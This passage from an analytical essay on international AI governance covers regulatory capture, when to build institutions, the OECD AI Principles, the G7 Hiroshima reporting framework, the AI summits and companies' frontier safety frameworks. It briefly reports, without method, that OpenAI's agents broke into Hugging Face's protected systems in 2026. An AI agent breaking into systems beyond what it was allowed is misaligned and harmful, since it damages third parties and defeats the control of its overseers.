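The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the companies it is supposed to control, because each company has a lot at stake while millions of members of the public each have little. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) adds that this can happen without corruption, because regulators rely on companies' expertise and people move between the two. An early AI institution would be especially exposed, since a handful of companies know the most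 about frontier models. Those companies could also afford to comply with expensive rules that would keep smaller rivals out.

Leading states can also write rules that favour themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons but not in the five it recognises as nuclear powers. Countries left out of the drafting may not join. Brazil did not join the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention until 2022, and India had not joined when Villalobos and Maas were writing, partly because neither country had helped negotiate it.

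Waiting helps only if power becomes more evenly spread. That could happen if more countries learn to make advanced chips. But Chesterman observes that much of the economy now depends on the leading AI companies' success, so governments may find them harder to regulate each year. I think the risk of capture is a better argument for including more countries and independent experts in the drafting than for postponing it.

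A strong institution could also become dangerous itself. If it could stop any training run in the world, whoever controlled it could decide which countries and companies had advanced AI. Collingridge drew on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought small steps and bargaining among the people affected prevent the worst mistakes of central planning. Collingridge wanted interest groups to share power, each with a veto.

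Governments could limit the danger by separating inspection from punishment, as in the nuclear system, and by requiring joint approval before anyone switched off a chip. But a veto that prevents abuse can also protect a country that cheats. Having no institution carries a similar risk, because a single company or government could gain overwhelming power by building superintelligence first.

### Lost benefits and slow forecasts

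Caution can cause deaths in ways that are hard to see. *Social Control of Technological Risks* estimates that coal-fired power in the United States killed 13,200 people in 2010 through respiratory illness, about three times the projected death toll of the Chernobyl disaster. According to the article, some nuclear safety precautions may be too expensive, and if their cost keeps coal plants open, they also cause deaths. Rules that delayed a useful medical AI could do similar harm. Chesterman gives the example of stem-cell research, in which the United States fell behind after a 2001 moratorium.

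Kolt and colleagues answer that the harm from delay can grow exponentially, while the burden of early action often grows only linearly. If the number of systems with a flaw doubles every month, it will be 64 times as large after six months, whereas six extra monthly safety tests cost six times as much as one. They compare this to a pandemic, in which a lockdown does the most good if it is imposed before anyone has complete information.

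This argument is convincing for failures that spread from system to system, though Kolt and colleagues accept that it depends on how closely the systems are connected. It is less convincing for a general pause, because scientific progress also builds on itself and the benefits lost to a long pause could multiply.

The strongest reason to wait is that some forecasts put general AI decades away. If it arrives in 2050, the expert panel's median forecast, governments could start building an inspectorate in 2041 and still open it in time, assuming it takes as long as the IAEA's did. If they started now, they would have to design it around technology that may be obsolete by 2050, and pay for it in the meantime.

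But the panel itself estimated an even chance that general AI comes before 2050 if it comes this century, so starting in 2041 would be too late about half the time. Some dangers also come sooner, as the break-ins of 2026 did.

### When early action pays

The disagreement is about whether the expected loss from waiting exceeds the expected cost of acting early. Suppose, using invented numbers, that creating an institution early costs 1 unit and there is a 50% chance that it will need a redesign costing 4. The expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 4, or 3 units. If waiting risks an irreversible loss of 60 units that the institution would prevent, acting early is the better choice once the probability of that loss exceeds 3/60, or 5%.

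More generally, early action pays when

$$p > \frac{c + qr + b}{eL}$$

Here $p$ is the risk of the loss if governments wait, $L$ is the size of the loss, and $e$ is the share of the risk that the institution would remove. The institution costs $c$ to create and has a chance $q$ of a redesign costing $r$. The last term, $b$, is the expected cost of any permanent harm the institution does, and is zero in the first example.

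| Change to the example | Expected cost of acting early | Expected loss prevented per 1% of risk | Risk above which early action pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.6 | 5% |
| A redesign costs 1 instead of 4 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5% |
| A redesign is certain | 5 | 0.6 | 8.3% |
| The institution has a 10% chance of doing permanent harm worth 60 | 9 | 0.6 | 15% |
| The institution removes only a quarter of the risk | 3 | 0.15 | 20% |
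| Both of the last two changes | 9 | 0.15 | 60% |

People who agree about the danger from AI can therefore still disagree about acting early. A small risk is enough to justify acting early for someone who expects a competent institution that governments can reform, but someone who expects a weak one that nobody can undo would have to think disaster more likely than not.

Bad institutions can be hard to undo. Multilateral treaties are so difficult to amend that Villalobos and Maas think a single detailed treaty could lock in the rules on AI for decades. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that early intervention can set a technology on a path that is hard to change with later rules.

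Governments can also wait for a limited time, an option the calculation leaves out. Suppose a two-year delay adds a 1% risk of the 60-unit loss, which is an expected loss of 0.6 units. If two more years of evidence cut the chance of a redesign from 50% to 25%, governments save 1 unit on average, and the delay is worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if the added risk is above about 1.7%, or if governments learn little from the evidence.

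### Agree on the aims first

The second row of the table is close to Collingridge's advice, which was to make mistakes easy to fix. Framework conventions try to do this by binding governments only to broad duties at first and leaving the detail to later protocols, which governments negotiate at a regular conference with the help of a secretariat. Governments that disagree about AI safety might still sign such a convention, and they could write the detailed rules once they knew more.

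The drawback is that the detailed rules may take a long time. The climate convention entered into force in 1994, the Kyoto Protocol in 2005 and the Paris Agreement in 2016. The biodiversity convention's first protocol entered into force ten years after the convention, and another did so after 21. The ozone convention is the exception, as its Montreal Protocol entered into force less than four months after it. Governments often choose a framework because they cannot agree on anything more specific. They may still disagree after signing it, and some may refuse to join the protocols.

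Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention, with detailed duties where states already agree and basic checks that the conference could improve without a new protocol. The convention on hazardous waste partly follows this model, since it set detailed transport rules from the start and left liability for later. The AI convention they propose would also list the protocols members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and offer access to markets or to AI itself as a reward for compliance.

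These changes would help, but governments may still fail to agree even if a deadline makes them negotiate. Market access is a strong incentive only if the largest markets take part. Even the areas of supposed agreement may be small. One red line that Villalobos and Maas suggest is a ban on highly advanced AI that can plan over long periods. Companies already run agents that carry out long tasks, so governments would have to decide which of these agents the ban covered, and that could take as long as negotiating a protocol.

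### Dates for review and expiry

A review clause makes members reconsider an agreement at set times while it remains in force. A sunset clause ends the agreement on a set date unless members renew it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. New START also had an end date and expired in 2026 with no replacement.

Sunset clauses make a bad institution easier to end, but they also help governments that want to end a good one, because they only have to refuse to renew it. An institution that needed renewal every five years, with an 80% chance each time, would have only a 51% chance of surviving three renewals. A review clause is safer for rules that must not lapse, though members may hold the review and change nothing.

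Domestic AI rules show that a rule that is easy to revise can also be easy to remove. President Biden's 2023 executive order required AI developers to report to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU revised the AI Act to postpone the duties on high-risk uses. Both changes may have been right, but neither came from a neutral review of the evidence. Kolt and colleagues note that the Act does not specify what information would justify changing its list of high-risk uses.

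Provisional bodies are quicker to set up, as the temporary aviation organisation of 1945 was, and their members can test procedures before making them permanent. They can also last much longer than planned. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1948 as a stopgap until a full trade organisation could open. That organisation never opened, and the agreement stayed in place until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. The agreement helped to cut tariffs, but for most of that time a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling.

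A provisional body is also usually weaker. Suppose one costs 0.5 units and has a 50% chance of needing a 1-unit redesign, so its expected cost is 1 unit. If it removes only a quarter of the risk, it is worth building only when the risk exceeds 6.7%. That threshold is higher than the 5% in the original example, even though the body costs a third as much.

### Powers that start later

Governments could instead build the capacity now and agree that stronger powers will take effect only when specific evidence appears. They would hire inspectors, develop monitoring equipment and practise at sites that volunteered. A treaty might open large data centres to inspection once two of three designated laboratories found that a model could break into protected computer systems on its own. If such a trigger had existed in July 2026, OpenAI's agents would probably have set it off.

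This would save time only if governments ratified the treaty while the powers were still dormant. If they only promised to negotiate later, the usual years of delay would begin when the evidence arrived. Governments would also have to pay staff who might have little to do for years, and resist cutting their budget.

Choosing the trigger would be difficult. California's definition of a reportable incident is so narrow that it may not have covered even the Hugging Face attack. A broader trigger would produce more false alarms. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators sometimes act on interim test results instead of waiting for a complete study. In a treaty between rivals, the government whose company failed the test would have a strong reason to dispute the result, so the treaty would need to name the testers and the procedure in advance.

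The UN Charter shows the risk of giving an institution powers first and leaving its capacity for later. Article 43 says members will make armed forces available to the Security Council under special agreements. No country has concluded such an agreement since the Charter entered into force in 1945.

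## The OECD AI Principles and the G7 reporting framework

Governments have mostly avoided arguments about the powers of an AI institution by agreeing on principles that grant no powers. Usually, experts draft a short text, governments adopt it, a secretariat collects reports on what each participant has done, and participants compare the results. Nobody can force participants who fall behind to catch up, so this method relies on embarrassment and imitation.

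The OECD has worked like this for decades. It can also adopt Decisions, which legally bind every member that does not abstain, but for AI it chose a Recommendation, which governments are only expected to do their best to follow.

### Twelve months to a text

In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group. The group included more than 50 people from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society, and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the resulting principles on 22 May 2019, according to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's 36 members at the time signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, as AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports.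 A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from the OECD's.

The text has two halves, together known as the OECD AI Principles.

| For everyone who develops or uses AI | For governments |
|---|---|
| Use AI to benefit people and the planet | Invest in AI research and development |
| Respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values | Support the data, computing and networks that AI needs |
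| Be open about AI systems and help people understand their outputs | Make policies that fit with other countries' rules |
| Keep systems robust, secure and safe | Train people and prepare for changes in jobs |
| Take responsibility for how systems work | Cooperate internationally |

Much of the wording leaves room for judgement. For example, developers should explain what led to an output "where feasible and useful".

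In May 2024 ministers revised the principles to cover misinformation, deliberate misuse and environmental damage. They also added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that behaves in undesired ways. By November 2025 the principles had 49 adherents, which GPPi lists as the 38 current OECD members, ten other countries and the EU. The committee's next report on how governments are applying them is due by May 2029, and after that it has to report only once every ten years. The OECD has also published practical guidance. This includes advice for companies on managing AI risks, published in February 2026, and a toolkit for policymakers, published that June.

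### How a definition became law

The principles have had their clearest effect through their definition of an AI system. The OECD describes it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect its surroundings. The requirement to infer probably excludes a payroll program that multiplies hours by wages, since it only applies a formula that somebody wrote, but the definition covers the software that drafts discharge letters for the hospital in Ghana.

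The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in 2023. The new definition lists "content" among a system's outputs, to make clear that it covers systems that generate text or images. It also allows for systems whose objectives are implicit and systems that keep changing after release. The committee approved the definition on 16 October, and the OECD's governing council adopted it on 8 November.

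EU lawmakers were then finishing the AI Act, and the Council of Europe was negotiating its AI treaty. Both adopted the updated definition, according to an implementation report by the OECD (2024). The definition bound nobody in November 2023, but it now helps determine which products fall under European law, where companies face large fines. It will also help determine what the treaty covers for its parties once it is in force.

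The influence may have run in both directions. The EU takes part in the OECD's work, and GPPi found that European officials were anxious to keep the treaty consistent with the AI Act. They had good reason to want the same definition in all three texts, and the OECD was a convenient place to agree on it with the United States and Japan. Companies benefit either way because they can determine once whether their product counts as AI, though they still have to find out separately what each law requires.

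### Whether the principles changed national policy

Only a few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 countries then adhering to the principles had one. The OECD's database held 1,020 AI policies from 70 jurisdictions, 850 of them from the 46 adhering countries and the EU. That is an average of about 18 policies per adherent and about seven for each of the other jurisdictions.

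This is weak evidence that the principles had any effect. Most adherents are rich countries, which would probably have written more AI policies anyway, and all governments had other reasons to act in those years, including the release of ChatGPT. Officials also report their own countries' policies to the database, and those who work with the OECD regularly may report more diligently.

The OECD also seems to count almost any AI policy as following its principles. Its page *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* refers to more than 1,000 such policies by May 2023, but the whole database held only 1,020 eight months later. Investing in AI research is one of the ten principles, so a government that subsidised a computing centre without considering the OECD would still be following it.

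Documents that draw on the principles are better evidence. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had based national strategies on them, and the British and Israeli governments' own AI principles reflect them. Officials in those countries had clearly read the text, though they might have written much the same documents without it.

The OECD also sent governments a questionnaire. Most respondents said adhering to the principles had helped them, but some found them hard to turn into practical measures. One said more work might be needed to assess how well the principles deal with the risks of frontier AI. Few governments answered every question. Only 17 respondents chose the main opportunities from generative AI, and only seven chose the main risks.

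A better test would compare similar countries before and after one of them adhered to the Principles. Even that would be difficult, because a government is most likely to adhere when it is already working on AI policy.

### A code of conduct for developers

The OECD principles address everyone from ministries to small software firms. The G7 wanted more specific guidance for companies that build the most advanced systems. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and by December had adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions. Under the code, developers should, for example, identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, report publicly on its abilities and limits, and help users recognise AI-generated content.

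The code took seven months, but creating a way to check whether organisations followed it took longer. G7 ministers asked for one in March 2024. The *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* describes how 20 organisations from ten countries tested a draft questionnaire that summer. The OECD opened the reporting framework in February 2025 and published the first 19 reports around the start of May, about two years after the process began.

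The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. They covered how an organisation:

- identifies and evaluates risks
- manages those risks and keeps its systems secure
- tells users what its systems can and cannot do
- organises oversight and handles incidents
- labels AI-generated content
- invests in safety research
- tries to spread the benefits of AI

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 25 reports from 2025 and 35 from 2026. The table shows what the best-known developers had filed. The page counts come from an appendix by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.

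| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 pages | Filed |
| Amazon | 23 pages | Pledged, not filed |
| Google | 28 pages | Probably filed (one American entry has no name) |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | Filed |
| Microsoft | 60 pages | Filed |
| Mistral AI | None | Pledged, not filed |
| Meta and xAI | None | None |
| DeepSeek and other Chinese developers | None | None |

Meta and xAI were eligible but did not take part. DeepSeek was not eligible when the framework opened, because participants had to be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI or a jurisdiction that had adhered to the OECD principles. The Ghanaian firm that chose DeepSeek's model would therefore find nothing about it in the framework's reports.

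Participation seems to depend a good deal on which country is leading the process. Nine of the 25 reports from 2025 came from Japan, which had started the process, and none came from France. In 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of a new version of the framework, ten French organisations reported. The OECD (2026) named about 55 organisations that had promised in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had published a report by the end of November.

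### What the reports reveal and omit

In its own analysis of the first 20 reports, the OECD (2025) found that many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail.

Bogen and colleagues, a group mostly from Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, read 24 of the reports, surveyed 110 people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They saw value in the questionnaire because filling it in can make a company bring its policies together, notice gaps and decide who is responsible for what. Business customers can also use the answers when they choose a supplier.

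But most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate existing measures from planned or trial ones. On privacy, they tended to say they had policies without explaining how they kept personal details out of training data.

Part of the problem was that many questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how. The section on incidents has a similar weakness, since a company can describe its procedures for handling them without mentioning any that have happened.

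The organisations under the closest public scrutiny did not always give the most detail. Some leading developers answered briefly and linked to documents on their own websites, which they can change later. A customer comparing Anthropic with Microsoft would have to follow many of those links. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, shorter than the 14-page report from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, although length is a poor measure of quality.

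The G7 wanted the reports to be comparable, but in the first round they were not. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Researchers who had interviewed 11 of the participants met objections when they suggested ranking or scoring the reports. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose weaknesses, a serious difficulty for a method that relies on embarrassment.

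Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, should help with some of this. It has separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use other people's systems, and it covers AI agents. The OECD still publishes reports without reviewing or checking them, and states that taking part does not certify that an organisation follows the code. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies at least say which parts of a report an independent auditor has examined.

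Even the good practices described in the reports may owe little to the G7. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noticed that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. A company preparing for enforceable European rules can already answer many of the OECD's questions.

The G7's compliance scores measure whether governments keep their commitments, not whether companies such as OpenAI or Google follow the code. The G7 Research Group's *G7 France* puts compliance with commitments on AI and other digital technology at 94% for those made in 2024, and at 83% by December 2025 for those made that year. The 83% figure covers six of the record 70 commitments that leaders made on these subjects.

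### Two other clubs

Canada and France founded the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020 as a separate initiative to run research and pilot projects. Many of its members also belonged to the OECD, and in July 2024 it merged with the OECD's AI work under the partnership's name. It now has 46 countries and the EU, all taking part as equals, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The merger is a rare case of governments combining AI bodies instead of creating another.

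A new member must adhere to the OECD principles, show that it actively promotes responsible AI and pay only €20,000 a year. The existing members must also approve each applicant by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has by far the widest membership. Its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, adopted in November 2021, applies to all 194 members, including China and nearly every developing country. Governments can assess how ready they are to apply it, and UNESCO published Saudi Arabia's assessment in December 2024, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Kingdom Joins OECD Recommendation on AI, First International Standard in Field*. This near-universal coverage is weak evidence of commitment, because no member had to sign or ratify anything to be covered.

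### The price of easy agreement

Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, adhered to the OECD principles in June 2025. The principles include respect for democratic values, but they did not oblige the country to change how it is governed. Fewer countries would probably have joined a treaty with the same wording and a court to enforce it.

A shared definition of AI is useful to a government whatever its other policies, and the OECD could update its definition in weeks because no parliament had to approve the change. The same method would work for agreeing on a definition of a reportable incident.

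The method is much weaker when a company or government has something to lose. The United States adheres to the principles, which say that AI systems should be secure and that people should be able to override them. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Recommendation gave other adherents no formal way to complain, inspect OpenAI's test environment or impose a penalty. OpenAI's reports to the OECD are also voluntary.

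Governments could give the framework more force without negotiating a treaty. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments consider the reports when they buy AI systems or award funding. Nearly 60 countries belong to a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process. If the larger member countries bought AI only from companies with independently audited reports, Meta and xAI would have a commercial reason to file one, and Anthropic might need to file a report longer than ten pages.

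## The AI summits since Bletchley Park and the companies' commitments

The AI summits work much like the OECD's principles, but with a deadline and an audience. A government volunteers to host, chooses the agenda and invites the others. States sign a declaration, companies make promises, and the next summit is supposed to review them. Governments have found signing much easier than reviewing, and have mostly left the reviews to charities and researchers.

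### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government announced the first summit in June 2023 and held it less than five months later at Bletchley Park. The agenda focused on severe risks from frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration recognising that such systems could cause serious, even catastrophic harm. Both the United States and China signed, which was the summit's main diplomatic achievement.

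On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers on testing new models before release. Pinsent Masons reports that under the agreement governments would build their own testing capacity and might later develop shared standards. Four developers promised access to their models. Politico, cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, reported that by late April 2024 three of them had not given the British institute access before release.

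South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in May 2024, mostly online (Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, 2024). Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety, and agreed to link their AI safety institutes. Ministers from 27 nations, not including China, went further and promised to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the risk that a model helps someone build a biological or chemical weapon (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they were to carry out by the next summit.

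The Paris summit took place in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Its statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration, and France announced €109 billion of investment that week. The shared thresholds from Seoul did not appear. The statement noted the companies' commitments without assessing whether they had kept them.

About 60 countries and organisations, including China, signed the Paris summit's statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The US government gave no detailed explanation, though Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and warned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes on AI. The British government thought the statement was unclear about how countries would govern AI in practice and did too little on national security, so its objection was partly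 that the text left out the subject of the Bletchley summit.

A year later both countries and China endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts 88 countries and international organisations, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counts 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* counts 91 endorsers. The totals probably differ because some endorsers joined late. The declaration has seven pillars, or "chakras", which include training people, widening access to AI and making systems trustworthy and energy-efficient. Like the Paris statement, it is voluntary, so the United States probably objected in Paris to the contents and politics of the text rather than to any binding obligation.

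### Dilution or a fairer agenda

Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* argues that each summit has reflected its host. The Bletchley Park summit focused on existential risk, Seoul's on innovation and security, Paris's on economic and social effects, and New Delhi's on development and inclusion. The official title also changed, from AI Safety Summit to AI Action Summit in Paris and AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

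People who worry about severe risks see this as dilution. Their best evidence is what happened to the shared thresholds that ministers promised in May 2024, which would have given governments a common standard for when a model is too dangerous to release. The Paris summit did not take them up, and the New Delhi summit produced broad voluntary principles instead. Fortune described the week in New Delhi as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

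Others see a fairer agenda. Three times as many countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi text as signed at Bletchley, and many of them had never had a say in AI governance before. For the hospital in Ghana, whose supplier has to rent machines in Germany, access to computing power is a daily problem, and a threshold for catastrophic risk may seem remote. Many participants in New Delhi hoped that middle powers could stop a handful of American and Chinese companies from keeping most of AI's benefits.

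The second view explains why hosts added subjects, but not why they dropped the thresholds. France and India could have discussed jobs and access and still set aside an afternoon for the companies to present their safety frameworks. Severe risks also matter to poorer countries, since a disease someone engineered with an AI model's help would not stay in the country that trained the model.

### The wait for Geneva

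The next summit will take place at the Palexpo centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its two priorities are using AI for prosperity and making the use of AI trustworthy, responsible and safe. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the summit's content as the Swiss government's delegate. The Swiss also plan preparatory events open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

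The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, said in February that the summit would focus on international law and commonly accepted global rules, as BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports. The August announcement mentions neither. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

| Summit | Date | Endorsers of the main statement | Months since the previous summit |
|---|---|---|---|
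| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | – |
| Seoul | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (27 nations for the ministers' statement) | Nearly 7 |
| Paris | February 2025 | About 60, without the United States and the United Kingdom | Nearly 9 |
| New Delhi | February 2026 | 88 to 91 | 12 |
| Geneva | June 2027 | – | 16 |

In 2024, Belfield expected a summit every six to twelve months, but the gaps between summits have grown each time. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows about threefold between the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, and sixteenfold between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

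### What the companies signed in Seoul

The first 16 signatories included most of the leading American developers, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, France's Mistral AI, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and one Chinese company, Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA joined later. DeepSeek, which made the Ghanaian hospital's model, never signed.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. This framework is the company's own policy for deciding when a model is too dangerous and what to do about it. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the eight clauses of the commitments.

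| Clause | What each company promised to do |
|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explain the choice, give examples and monitor how close its models are |
| III | Explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights |
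| IV | Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold, continue only if the remaining risk would stay below it, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this |
| VI | Assign responsibilities and enough resources, and keep reviewing its internal rules |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and share more with trusted bodies such as its home government |
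| VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing its models and its compliance |

Suppose a company sets its threshold at the ability to guide an amateur through making a known pathogen, and tests suggest that its next model is close to it. Under clause II the company should have anticipated this, and under clause III it should already have chosen safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Clause IV lets it continue if it judges that the filters reduce the risk enough. If no safeguard does, it has to stop. The company makes all these judgements itself, although governments and outside testers may advise it.

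The text also lets companies change their approach to any of the eight clauses as the science develops. They only have to announce the change and give their reasons.

### Who met the deadline

The deadline for publishing safety frameworks was 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. An early-2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists frameworks from ten of the original 16 signatories, including a draft from xAI. Its main list does not include IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's policy for AI on its devices. Inflection AI, Zhipu, the Technology Innovation Institute in the Emirates and Paris-based Mistral had published nothing.

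The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter test and found that only six of the 16 companies had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

Few of the remaining companies published frameworks afterwards. By December 2025 NVIDIA had done so, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories, but METR still listed six without one.

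Even so, the deadline seems to have influenced many of the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the Seoul summit opened. Eight more companies published theirs by about the time of the Paris summit, nine months later. Some might have done so anyway because European rules were on the way, but the public deadline probably led them to publish sooner.

The companies that had the most attention also did best on an earlier set of voluntary promises, made to the White House from July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. All six also produced some kind of framework by the Seoul deadline. Voluntary promises may therefore be least effective with less prominent developers,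 whose models can also become dangerous as frontier abilities spread.

### What the frameworks contain

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company could have scored 54% just by copying the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

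These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The criteria also describe an ideal that older industries took decades to reach. The evaluators work for SaferAI, a non-profit that had also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The results still show that the companies took some clauses more seriously than others. Ten of the 12 had reasonably clear rules for deciding whether a model may proceed, as clause IV calls for, but most were vague about pausing, using phrases such as "may consider". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, the core of clause II, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has crossed its own threshold. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside testers write their reports without interference.

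xAI shows how little a threshold can matter. Its draft framework of February 2025 contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July it released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded them, without the report on test results that it had promised to publish. The final framework came out in August with the thresholds removed.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a wider assessment from July 2026, was not much more favourable. Its grades for safety frameworks ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for two companies. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risk, and several of its seven reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Mistral, which failed overall, objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add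 their own controls. This objection is fair for ordinary business uses but is a poor answer to clause IV, because a customer who wants to misuse a model will not add controls to it.

### How companies revised their promises

According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. Three companies revised their frameworks in different ways.

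| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Did it explain the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI (August 2025) | Outside experts would test its safeguards, and it would notify law enforcement "immediately" | No commitment to outside tests of safeguards, and it "may" notify law enforcement | Not clearly |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example | The same threshold without a figure, and permission to justify a release by comparing its risk with competitors' | Not clearly |
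| Anthropic (February 2026) | A pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place | No such pledge, and stronger safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry | Yes, at length |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A slower laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. Third, no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably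 need help from national security agencies.

AI companies face the same problem as rival states, since one that pauses alone falls behind. Anthropic thinks less careful companies would then lead. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. The new policy keeps the existing safeguards but replaces the pledge to pause with public, non-binding safety goals and a report on overall risk every three to six months.

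The old pledge was also weaker than many people believed. Since its second version, the policy had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the promise was binding. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable.

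Anthropic's reasoning also suggests that it did not trust the Seoul commitments. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all signed clause IV, so each of Anthropic's main American rivals had promised to stop in the same circumstances. If Anthropic had expected them to keep that promise, it would have had much less reason to drop its own. Comparisons with competitors weaken the commitments further, because once several companies measure their risk against one another's, each can lower its standards on the grounds that another has done so.

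It is unclear whether Anthropic broke the commitments, and the summits have nobody to settle the question. Dropping the pledge seems to contradict clause IV, but the text lets companies change their approach if they publish their reasons, which Anthropic did. On that reading, xAI and Google DeepMind did worse, because they did not clearly explain their changes, even though those changes were smaller.

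The frameworks now matter more in law than at the summits. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must give the AI Office a framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework. These requirements make the surviving promises more credible, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is hard to violate.

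### Who could follow up

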